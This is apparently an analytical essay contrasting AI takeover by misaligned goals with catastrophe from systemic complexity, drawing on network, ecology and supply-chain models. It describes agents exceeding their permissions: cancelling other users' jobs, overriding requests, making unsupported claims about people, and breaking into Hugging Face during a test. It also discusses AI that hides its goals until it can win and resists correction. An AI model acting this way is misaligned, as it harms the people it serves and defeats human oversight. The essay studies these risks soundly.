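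*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out to describe a catastrophe that does not need misaligned AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to look after people. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to attend to their citizens. In the milder version, people become richer while their votes and purchases matter less and less. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

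Kulveit and colleagues write that institutions could drift away from human interests in this way even if every AI system successfully followed its instructions. One objection is that obedient AI systems would seem to leave their owners in power. The outcome might then be a tyranny of a few people rather than a loss of human influence as such. Kulveit and colleagues reply that an owner who keeps overruling the AI loses to competitors who don't, so even owners may control each machine without controlling where the economy is going.

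This account therefore survives both replacements, at least if its reasoning is right, but complexity is only a secondary cause in it. Laws and markets that nobody can understand would make it harder for people to regain influence. The main cause is their loss of bargaining power, which could happen even in an economy that everyone understood. Sienicki and Sienicki, who sketch a similar path of gradual delegation, point out that dependence does not necessarily lead to disempowerment either.

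### Experiments on groups of AI agents

All these accounts rely on the idea that AI systems that behave acceptably individually can do harm together. Three studies from autumn 2026 tested this idea on a small scale.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 of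 the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445.

The agents had to decide how to trade lives against money, and the teams' programs saved more money and missed more patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did, which means 16 or 17 more missed cases among 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles that would attract many readers without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behavior on one task from its behavior on the other.

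Agents in teams mostly kept to the work the manager had assigned them. They were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, single agents had a 24-point advantage on the sepsis task. This shrank to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. This adjustment cannot prove cause and effect, and on the news task it consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Still, the pattern is familiar from human organisations, with each programmer sensibly doing its own job and none assigned to check the whole program.

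Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one programmer the authority to fix anything in the system that endangered patients. Teams that worked this way did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios to compare groups of agents that each served a different person with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents that could message one another achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent. Many agents in the larger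 groups did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of 4 to 10 per cent in groups of 16.

Some of the failures were caused by timing. When agents arranged group meals and trips, one user always had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. The researchers then reran cases in which Opus 5 agents had failed. Without any changes, 46 per cent of the reruns succeeded, compared with 73 per cent when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

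Some of these agents behaved badly. In the meal and trip scenarios, agents overrode the special request in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of runs, and the two Claude models made unsupported claims about people in more than half. In the computing scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that the overrides or unsupported claims caused the poor results. The experiment with blocked orders is better evidence that harm can occur without bad goals, because the same models did much better when only the timing changed.

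A third experiment isolates coordination more cleanly. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents in which each agent chose where to send a request. With one of the models, groups completed an average of 5.12 out of eight jobs when all nine agents were given the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each was given a different number. Across all groups, the agents picked each option about equally often in both conditions, so the improvement came entirely from how the choices were spread within each group. Giving agents different numbers didn't help with every model, and one model made the same choice whatever number it was given.

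These results support the general idea that well-behaved parts can form a harmful whole, but they come from small, self-contained tasks, and the researchers found easy remedies for many of the failures. Remedies may be harder to apply among strangers. As Paliskara and colleagues point out, a shared workspace may not have a leader, and an economy has no manager who could appoint a company as safety lead. Handing everything to one coordinator usually did better in their experiments, but it would create a common point of failure for everyone the coordinator served.

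### How the two catastrophes would differ

| | Misaligned goals | Complexity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Capability required | AI that can outwit or overpower the people trying to stop it | No particular level; ordinary software may be enough |
| Adversary | The AI resists correction | None |
| Warning signs | The AI may hide them | Outages and slower repairs, unless failures are rare |
| Speed | Possibly sudden, but also possible over decades | A slow build-up, then perhaps a fast collapse |
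| Likely endpoint | Extinction or permanent loss of human influence | Collapse without recovery, or a gradual loss of influence |
| Main remedies | Better training and testing of AI, and limits on its power | Spare capacity, simpler designs and independent backups |

An adversary makes the most difference to recovery. Nothing in a broken power grid works against the people repairing it. But after the chain of failures that Christiano imagines, powerful influence-seeking systems would remain, and people probably could not get rid of them.

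A good safety record is also less reassuring when an AI has hidden goals, because the AI has a reason to behave well until it can win. A fragile power grid has no goals to hide, and engineers can learn from its small failures. Christiano adds that a society that is good at stopping small AI failures may never get the warning of a medium-sized one. Manheim has the same worry about complexity that builds up unnoticed between rare failures.

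There have already been some warnings of misaligned behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Paliskara and colleagues cite the break-in as an example of serious harm from a system of many agents. Under the sorting test, it counts as a case of misaligned goals, however many agents took part, because agents that did what OpenAI wanted would not have broken in.

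Complexity catastrophes and those caused by misaligned goals differ more in their causes than in their outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises three ways Bales (2024) thought AI could disempower people. AI systems could actively exercise power over them, undermine their ability to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. The first suggests an AI with goals of its own, but the other two could also come about through dependence on obedient machines.

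Kasirzadeh recommends international control of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, to guard against a sudden takeover. For accumulating harms, she recommends many bodies that each watch one sector and share their data. Kulveit and colleagues would measure how many major company decisions AI makes and how complicated legislation is becoming, and would require AI systems to produce work that people can understand. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a limit grows with the profit it costs.

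Solving one problem would not solve the other. A perfect method for giving AI the right goals would leave a badly designed power grid as fragile as before. It might even make people depend on machines faster, since they hand over more work to machines they trust.

### Where the two dangers merge

Complexity can prevent people from finding out which danger they face. To check an AI's goals, an overseer has to know what it is doing and what it would do if conditions changed. Researchers can currently read only part of what happens inside a large model, so they also rely on watching its behaviour. But if the AI trades in an electricity market too intricate for the regulator to follow, the regulator will struggle to tell whether an odd purchase is a sensible precaution, a mistake or the start of an attempt to gain control.

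In his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects the most likely takeovers to happen in a world where "very few humans" understand the most important domains. People there would need AI to check AI, and he warned in a 2019 essay that the automated checkers could develop the same influence-seeking behaviour as the systems they check. Military leaders might one day give an order and find that nothing happens, because their authority depends on a long chain of automated systems. Investigators might then be unable to apply the sorting test, since a failure that an AI started on purpose could look just like one that began with a fault.

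A catastrophe would have two causes if an AI had misaligned goals and the complexity of the systems involved kept people from noticing them in time. It would not happen if the AI were obedient, so it is not an example of complexity alone causing a catastrophe. But people might have noticed the misaligned goals if the systems had been simpler. Someone who rejects the claim that complexity alone could cause an existential catastrophe can therefore still have a good reason to want simpler systems.

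### Would society correct itself?

A slow catastrophe gives people time to react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of that reaction. In Jedlička's view, the scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that restrains it, and the people in them watch passively as society declines.

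People would probably resist, as they have before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, creative workers have gone on strike to demand protection from AI. The same loss of influence is also unlikely to happen everywhere at once, because the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control over how companies deploy it. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval large enough to redirect its development before it arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

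The criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she lists as an open question how to recognise when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. But Jedlička is right that the "perfect storm" is less plausible because it contains almost no successful corrections.

Whether corrections would be enough depends on how fast they work. Suppose a harmful dependence would grow by 5 per cent a year if nobody reacted. It would halve in about 23 years if people's reactions undid 8 per cent a year, but double in about 35 years if they undid only 3 per cent. Neither side has measured these rates, so the fact that people resist does not show whether their corrections would be enough.

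The best reply to Jedlička is that AI could remove the means by which people have corrected society before. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the workers. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a correction in one part of society can weaken another. If people lose their wages and the state supports them with taxes on AI companies, they become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. Countries that refuse to hand decisions to AI might fall behind countries that hand them over. Jedlička's own history partly supports this reply, since the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that have often escaped technological traps may not escape the next one.

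This reply works better for gradual disempowerment than for complexity. When a power grid fails, its customers want it back and its owner loses money every hour, so both still have strong reasons to repair it, but they have difficulty knowing what to repair. Christiano expects popular movements for reform in a world that people no longer understand, but thinks most would be badly directed because people would sense that something was wrong without knowing what. After a long blackout, for example, voters might demand a new automated monitoring system, which would add another part that could fail.

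## Calculating whether complexity makes failures spread

An extra part can make a system more likely to fail if the system needs that part to run, or less likely to fail if the part is a spare. Mathematical models can show which effect is larger under given assumptions. The models below are ordered roughly from simple to realistic. Their results about complexity differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how the parts depend on one another.

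### Parts that must all work

In the simplest model, the whole system stops if any part stops. Manheim uses this model to show how the risk from dependence accumulates. If part *i* fails with probability F_i, and the parts fail independently, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − F_i). Each term 1 − F_i is the chance that one part survives, and multiplying these terms together (∏) gives the chance that every part survives.

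If each part has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a system of 100 such parts has a 9.5 per cent chance of failing and a system of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance, even though the parts are equally reliable.

If each of the 1,000 parts has a spare that is just as reliable, a part and its spare both fail only once in a million years, and the chance that the system fails drops from 63 to 0.1 per cent. The system now has twice as many parts but is about 600 times less likely to fail. So even in the simplest model, counting parts is not enough to tell whether a system is fragile.

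### May's limit

Parts can also disturb one another without breaking. In an ecosystem, for example, a change in the number of rabbits changes the number of foxes, which changes the number of rabbits again. In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May published a counterexample to the idea, once held by many ecologists, that having many such interactions makes an ecosystem more stable. They had reasoned that a predator with several kinds of prey can survive the loss of one.

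May imagined *S* species living together at steady numbers. Any two of them affect each other with probability *C*, and the typical strength of an effect is σ. Each effect is equally likely to be helpful or harmful. Without the others, each species would return to its usual number after a disturbance, at a rate May set to 1. When *S* is large, the whole system almost certainly returns to its steady state after a small disturbance if σ√(SC) is below 1, and almost certainly moves away from it if σ√(SC) is above 1.

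The square root appears because the effects partly cancel. About SC other species affect each species, and the sum of that many random effects grows only with the square root of their number. The system becomes unstable roughly when this combined effect is stronger than each species' own tendency to recover.

*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) gives an example with σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1. The limit is 40 species, because 0.5 × √(40 × 0.1) = 1. A system with 160 species could be stable only if the effects were less than half as strong. The mathematics applies to any system of differential equations at equilibrium, so in principle it could also describe a market or a power grid.

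Rainforests have far more than 40 species, so May's set-up must differ from a rainforest in some way. Allesina and Tang changed only how the effects were arranged, keeping their average size the same and helpful effects as common as harmful ones. When they paired the effects as predator and prey, so that one species in each pair gains and the other loses, the limit rose from 40 species to 304. When they made both effects in each pair helpful or both harmful, it fell to 15.

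Predators and prey stabilise each other because more rabbits feed more foxes, which then eat more rabbits. Similarly, a shortage in a market raises the price, so people buy less and the shortage eases. A bank run instead grows, because each withdrawal gives other customers a reason to withdraw.

Dividing a system into groups can also make it more stable. May noted that a community of 12 species with 15 per cent of the possible links was almost never stable if the links were scattered at random. If the same number of links lay inside three separate groups of four species, the community was stable 35 per cent of the time.

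Measurements from real ecosystems do not show the pattern that May's formula predicts. *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2016) calculated the stability of 116 food webs from seas, lakes and land. Webs with more species, more links or more variable effects between species were no less stable. The researchers then altered the webs to find out what kept them stable. Real webs have many weak effects and a few strong ones, and when the researchers replaced these with effects drawn from a bell curve, the more complex webs became less stable, as May's formula predicts. Removing the correlation between each predator's effect on its prey and the prey's effect on the predator had a similar but weaker result.

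Jacquet and colleagues disagree with Allesina and Tang, who had calculated that weak effects would make predator–prey systems less stable. Jacquet and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because their food webs had only 6 to 54 species, while the theory is for very large systems. They calculated stability from data on diets and populations, without disturbing any actual ecosystem.

Expecting the same protection in technology would be risky. Ecologists can study only ecosystems that have lasted, since an unstable one would probably have lost species before anyone measured it. The internet and global supply chains have not been through such a long period of selection. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) treats May's result as a baseline for comparison and quotes his call to study the "devious strategies of nature" that keep ecosystems stable. Engineers would have to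 deliberately build equivalents of those strategies into technology.

A system can also be unstable in May's sense without collapsing. In *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025) grew 17 communities of bacteria, each from a pool of 20 species. Nine settled into a steady state, while the other eight kept fluctuating. Most of the original species died out in every community, but the lack of a steady state did not destroy the fluctuating communities, which had about twice as many surviving species as the steady ones.

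Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited*, proposes asking which structures keep a system stable as it grows, and how quickly it recovers. Imagine two systems that May's condition would count as stable. A disturbance shrinks by about 10 per cent a day in the first and 1 per cent a day in the second. After a month, the first is nearly back to normal, but the second still has about three-quarters of the disturbance left, and another shock may arrive before it recovers.

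### Two networks that need each other

May's formula applies to small disturbances, not to one as large as a power station shutting down. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models what happens when many parts of a network stop working at once and a second network depends on it. Its example is a power grid and the communication network that controls it, both of which were involved in Italy's 2003 blackout.

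Each power station in the model depends on one communication node for control, and that node depends on the same station for electricity. Links within each network are random. The modellers first remove some power stations, which stops the communication nodes that depend on them. This can split the communication network into pieces, and only the largest piece keeps working. Power stations that relied on nodes in the smaller pieces then shut down, which can split the power grid in the same way. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

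A single random network whose nodes have an average of *k* links breaks into small, disconnected pieces when the share of surviving nodes drops below 1/*k*. For the two interdependent networks, the threshold is 2.4554/*k*. The table shows what share of nodes would have to fail at random to reach each threshold. In the interdependent case, these failures are in only one of the two networks.

| Average links per node | Failures that break a single network | Failures that break two interdependent networks |
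|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 2% |
| 3 | 67% | 18% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 10 | 90% | 75% |

The interdependent networks also fail more suddenly. A single network's working part shrinks gradually to nothing as the network approaches its threshold. With four links per node, the interdependent pair still has 31 per cent of its nodes working at the threshold, but no large working piece just below it. An operator who judged the danger by how much was still working would get little warning.

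Buldyrev and colleagues write that losing a very small fraction of nodes can break up the whole system. In their model, this happens only when the networks have few links, as in the first row of the table. With ten links per node, the two networks survive the random loss of almost three-quarters of the nodes in one of them. Extra links within each network and dependence between the networks both make the system more complex, but the extra links protect the system and the dependence weakens it.

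Dependence also changes the value of hubs, which are nodes with very many links. Hubs help a single network survive random failures because most failures hit less important nodes. In the interdependent model, a major hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node fails. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) explain in their preprint that a network with a few hubs must also have more poorly connected nodes if the average number of links stays the same.

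Manheim cites this model as evidence that interdependent systems are far more likely to fail. But the modelled nodes have no batteries and cannot switch to another partner. Also, when a power line fails, its load moves to other lines and can overload them. Those lines may be far away, so power failures do not spread from one node to the next like an infection.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, compared simple contagion models with models that include more of the grid's physics. The power grid on its own was much more vulnerable in the physics-based models than in the contagion model. Yet in all but the most extreme case, stronger coupling between the power and communication systems made the physics-based grid less vulnerable. A plausible reason is that the connection, although it can spread failures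 between the networks, also lets operators see an overload and reduce it before it spreads.

### Supply networks near a cliff

Unlike power stations, companies choose how much to spend on their connections. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2021) models an economy in which companies make complicated products and decide how reliable their supply relationships should be.

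Each product needs *m* different inputs made to order, such as an engine designed for one aircraft. A company has *n* possible suppliers for each input, and each relationship works with probability *x*. A relationship might fail because of a strike, a late delivery or a misunderstanding about the specification. A company can produce only if, for every input, it has a working relationship with at least one supplier that can also produce. Those suppliers need the same from their own suppliers, and so on through many tiers, down to producers that need only standard goods.

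Let *r* be the share of companies able to produce. In a very deep supply network, companies and their suppliers are in the same position, so *r* must satisfy

r = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ.

Here *xr* is the chance that a given supplier can produce and deliver. The chance that all *n* suppliers of an input fail to deliver is (1 − xr)ⁿ, so the chance that the company gets that input from at least one of them is 1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ. Raising this to the power *m* gives the chance of getting all *m* inputs.

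With two inputs and two suppliers for each, the threshold takes only a few lines to find. Write *u* for *xr*. Leaving aside the solution in which nobody produces, the equation becomes

1/x = u(2 − u)².

For values of *u* between 0 and 1, the right-hand side reaches its maximum of 32/27 at u = 2/3. If 1/*x* is larger than that, the equation has no solution in which any company produces. The threshold is therefore x = 27/32, or about 0.844. At that point *r* is 64/81, so 79 per cent of companies are producing, but output falls to zero if relationships become even slightly less reliable.

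Adding a third essential input raises the threshold to about 0.904, so the network needs more reliable supply relationships to keep going. Keeping two inputs but adding a third supplier for each lowers the threshold to about 0.647. The two changes have opposite effects even though each raises a company's possible supply relationships from four to six.

The cliff exists only if companies need several made-to-order inputs. With one such input and two suppliers, output falls to zero gradually as *x* falls to 0.5. The cliff also disappears if companies can buy every input on an open market from whichever suppliers are operating. Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that real production is closer to their main model. When a natural disaster hits one supplier, its customers' other suppliers tend to lose business too, whereas they would gain business if they made substitutes.

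The supply chains must also be very long for the cliff to be steep. Applying the formula one tier at a time, with two inputs and two suppliers for each, gives these shares of companies still producing:

| Reliability of each relationship | After 5 tiers | After 10 tiers | With no limit on tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 87% | 83% | 0% |
| 80% | 74% | 42% | 0% |

At 84 per cent reliability, just below the threshold, it takes about 50 tiers of made-to-order inputs for output to fall almost to zero. In a chain of ten tiers, output falls more gradually as reliability drops past the threshold, but a drop from 85 to 80 per cent still cuts the share of working companies by about half.

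### Why companies might stop at the edge

A planner who ran this whole economy would never choose to be at the edge of the cliff, because output rises so steeply there that spending a little more on reliability would bring an enormous gain. If reliability was affordable, the planner would buy enough to be safely back from the edge. If it was too expensive, the planner would spend almost nothing on it.

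Each company counts only its own profit, so companies tend to spend less on resilience than the planner would. That alone doesn't explain why they would end up so close to the edge, which happens because two pressures balance there. When suppliers are very reliable, a company can save money by neglecting its relationships, since at least one supplier of each input will probably deliver anyway. As more companies do this, relationships weaken until the network reaches the edge and some companies can no longer produce. The companies still producing have fewer competitors and earn more, so it becomes profitable for them to maintain their relationships at just that level.

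Elliott and colleagues prove that this happens over a range of costs, so it doesn't require an unlucky coincidence. Their proof covers products with at least three made-to-order inputs, and numerical examples suggest that the result also holds for two. New companies can also push the economy towards the edge, because their competition lowers profits and gives all companies less reason to spend on reliability. Companies may stay near the edge even if they know that a shock is possible.

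An economy at the edge would look healthy. It could absorb many unrelated accidents, because with so many companies, a fire at one factory barely changes total output. One industry study counted 1,069 supply disruptions worldwide in six months of 2018, and the world economy kept going. The danger comes from something that makes every business relationship slightly worse at once, such as tighter credit, an epidemic or a growing backlog in the commercial courts.

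Real products differ in how many inputs and suppliers they have, but Elliott and colleagues find that production can still collapse suddenly. If one product is close to collapse, a small shock to its supply relationships can halt production of it and of every product that needs it, directly or through other products.

This is the best theoretical support here for the idea that ordinary business decisions could make an economy extremely fragile without malice or faulty AI. But it doesn't show that the real economy is that fragile. Finding out would require estimates of *x*, *m* and *n* for actual industries, and of how far companies can switch to standard parts when a special order fails.

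### Normal accidents

None of these models includes an operator who notices that something is wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow focused on operators in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that faults can combine in ways nobody planned for and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling leaves too little slack or delay for anyone to step in.

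Either property is manageable without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but the ways it can fail are fairly easy to understand, while a university is full of unexpected interactions that its staff have plenty of time to sort out. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow thought this put contradictory demands on its managers, because people on the spot need freedom to improvise when surprises occur, but tight coupling requires strict procedures and central control. Adding safety devices may not solve this, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

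Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way a system is built, not because they happen often. That makes the theory hard to test. A plant that has run safely for 30 years may have been well managed, or its accident may not have happened yet.

The main reply came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that seemed to have both of Perrow's properties but had few serious accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, treated small errors as warnings, and kept spare staff as well as spare equipment. They followed a strict hierarchy in normal times, but in an emergency decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, which is one way to resolve Perrow's contradiction.

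The Berkeley research shows that accident rates depend on how people organise the work as well as on complexity and coupling. It can't show how much these habits help, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Other organisations might have had the same habits and failed anyway. Aircraft carriers are also a favourable case, with a single chain of command and a government that pays for the training. Nobody commands the carmaker, the paint company and the pigment factory together, so these habits are harder to establish across a worldwide supply network.

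### Do backups fail independently?

In the model with 1,000 parts, spares cut the system's yearly chance of failure from 63 to 0.1 per cent, assuming that a part and its spare never fail for the same reason. A common-mode failure disables both, for example because they depend on the same cooling system. If one part failure in ten is of this kind, the system's yearly chance of failure rises to almost 10 per cent.

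Elliott and colleagues similarly assume that companies choose suppliers at random from a pool so large that two suppliers almost never depend on the same source. That assumption did not hold for the carmakers whose paint suppliers all turned out to use one pigment factory in 2011.

The formula for supply networks shows how much shared failures could matter. Suppose each product needs two inputs, each supply relationship works 95 per cent of the time, and there are five tiers of suppliers. With two independent suppliers for each input, more than 99 per cent of companies can produce. If the two suppliers always fail together, the second adds no protection, and the share falls to 4 per cent. Real suppliers will be somewhere between these extremes.

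Manheim cites research which found that, among firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing, 12 to 13 per cent of direct suppliers depended on the same second-tier suppliers. Most did not, so not every input depends on a shared supplier like the pigment factory. But one missing input is enough to halt a product that needs it, and a study that ends at the second tier will miss suppliers shared further up the chain.

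AI creates a newer kind of shared component. Suppose a company uses one AI model to make decisions and a second, from a different developer, to check them. The second is a good backup only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first. Several recent studies have measured whether models from different developers do.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models came from three competing companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

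Correlated errors make a second opinion less useful. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces the average squared error to (1 + 2ρ)/3 of one forecaster's. With independent errors, this is 33 per cent. With a correlation of 0.2, as among people, it is 47 per cent. With 0.77, as among AI models, it is 85 per cent, so consulting three models would be only slightly better than consulting one.

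Some of this correlation may come from the questions, because an event nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Tests with fixed answers avoid that problem. The human figures also come from other research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. If a question has three wrong answers and models pick among them at random, two models will match a third of the time. A vote among all 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which model was right.

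Models bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. The study also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. If that pattern continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but those that remain will be harder for another model to catch.

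These studies measured wrong answers on tests, not failures of power grids or hospitals. A shared error could cause large-scale damage only if many organisations acted on it without an independent check. For example, electricity companies in several countries might use similar models to plan for extreme weather, and all the models might underestimate the same unusual storm. Engineers can still limit the damage with a different kind of check, such as a physical limit on the current a line may carry. One advantage of a shared flaw is that a correction found by one company may work for all of them.

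### Structure, and what "zero" means

Together, the models give little support to the idea that complexity is dangerous in itself. A spare part, a third supplier and an extra link within a network all add complexity but make failure less likely, whereas an additional essential input or a hidden shared supplier makes it more likely. The number of parts alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is becoming more fragile. It is more useful to know which parts are essential, what can replace them and whether the replacements share a weakness.

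The models show that a small shock could cause a worldwide collapse of production if the structure is bad enough, but not how likely that is. Each model gives a threshold, and estimating a yearly risk would also require knowing how close real systems are to that threshold and how often the right kind of shock occurs.

Even a collapse to zero in a model would be much less severe than human extinction. In May's model, crossing the threshold means leaving a particular steady state. In the model of interdependent networks, it means that no large piece of the network survives, and the modellers assume that the small pieces stop working. A real town cut off from the grid might still get power from a generator or a hydroelectric dam.

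In the supply network model, zero output means that production stops only for goods that need long chains of made-to-order inputs. Producers that need only standard goods keep operating, but the formula gives zero because it describes an economy in which they make up almost none of the total. Elliott and colleagues also hold companies' decisions fixed during the shock, so no company finds a new supplier or redesigns a product to use a part that is still available. A real shortage would give companies strong reasons to do both.

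The number of deaths would depend on factors that none of these models includes, such as how much food is in storage and how long repairs take. A country with 60 days of food could survive a 30-day breakdown even if its industrial output fell to zero on the first day, but a 90-day breakdown could cause a famine. The calculation of how the failure spread would be the same in both cases.

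## Testing whether it is dangerous not to understand a technology

People have always depended on things they did not understand, usually without harm. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and few people who ride in lifts could say what would stop one from falling. The argument that complexity could be catastrophic assumes that it is dangerous to depend on something nobody understands, but this can be true only of some kinds of ignorance.

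### Three abilities and three holders

Using a technology, repairing it and building a new one are separate abilities. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who understands a car well enough to drive it but not to repair it. A mechanic can replace the car's engine computer but can't make one, because that takes a chip factory. Having a more advanced ability doesn't guarantee having a simpler one, either. A shipyard owner may know exactly what a ship can do and still be unable to sail it.

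It also matters who has these abilities. If only one person can repair a machine, the ability disappears when that person retires. Most modern technology depends on communities of specialists, which can know far more than any of their members. For example, pilots, mechanics, designers and suppliers can together fly an airliner, repair it and build another, as long as they can find one another.

Sometimes nobody has the ability. The last people who had it may have left, or nobody may ever have had it, as when two companies' programs interact under a load that neither company has tested. Code that an AI wrote and no programmer has studied could be another example. This ignorance is not always permanent. Microsoft's engineers, for example, repaired the fault behind the November 2026 outage.

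A society is most vulnerable when millions of people use a system every day and nobody can repair or replace it. But a household that can't repair its own boiler is in no danger if a heating engineer in town can.

### Measuring understanding with what-if questions

Asking people to explain a machine is a poor test of whether they understand it, because they may have memorised the explanation. As de Jong and De Haro argued in *Technological Understanding* (2025), understanding a technology is the ability to see how a device can achieve a practical aim. People with this ability can tell roughly what the device will do without running it. The two philosophers therefore propose measuring understanding by how many what-if questions a person can answer correctly and how specific those questions are.

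The right questions depend on the person's task. Operators should be able to say how a change in circumstances would affect the device. A crane driver, for example, should know how the weather and the angle of the slings affect how much the crane can safely lift. Designers should know what would happen if the device were different inside, for instance if it had a blue laser instead of a red one. People who repair a device need the same kind of knowledge as its designers, but usually less of it. Innovators and people looking for a substitute should be able to say whether another device would serve the same purpose.

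The test can also measure how well a group understands a technology. Suppose there are 20 questions about a town's water pumps and each of two engineers can answer ten. If both know the same ten answers, neither can answer the other ten questions, but the town loses no understanding when one engineer leaves. If one knows how to run the pumps and the other knows how to repair them, together they can answer all 20, but the town loses half its understanding when either leaves.

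The answers are hard to mark because nobody knows which are right if nobody understands the system. Engineers can instead write down their predictions, deliberately change something and see what happens, although this would be too risky to try on a whole national power grid. The proposal also has no numerical scale yet, and it covers physical devices, so someone would have to adapt it for software.

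### The case that understanding is unnecessary

In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. He was writing about algebra, where good notation lets people do almost mechanically what would otherwise take hard thought. He compared thinking to cavalry charges, which are limited in number and should be saved for decisive moments in a battle.

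The economist Friedrich Hayek quoted Whitehead in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) and applied the idea to markets. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, its price rises. Manufacturers all over the world then use less of it, though hardly any know why it is scarce. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and Hayek thought no central planner could ever collect it. On this view, it is normal and even useful that nobody understands the whole system.

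Both arguments show that people don't need to understand what they use, but both assume that someone else understands it. Mathematicians can prove the rules that other people apply mechanically, and miners and smelters know how to produce tin. A high price gives people a reason to learn smelting but doesn't provide the knowledge they need.

In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people improved a design that they understood poorly. The researchers gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a weight that could slide along each spoke, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. A wheel with its weights close to the axle is easier to set spinning, so it rolls faster. An unbalanced wheel can also start faster if its centre of mass begins high up.

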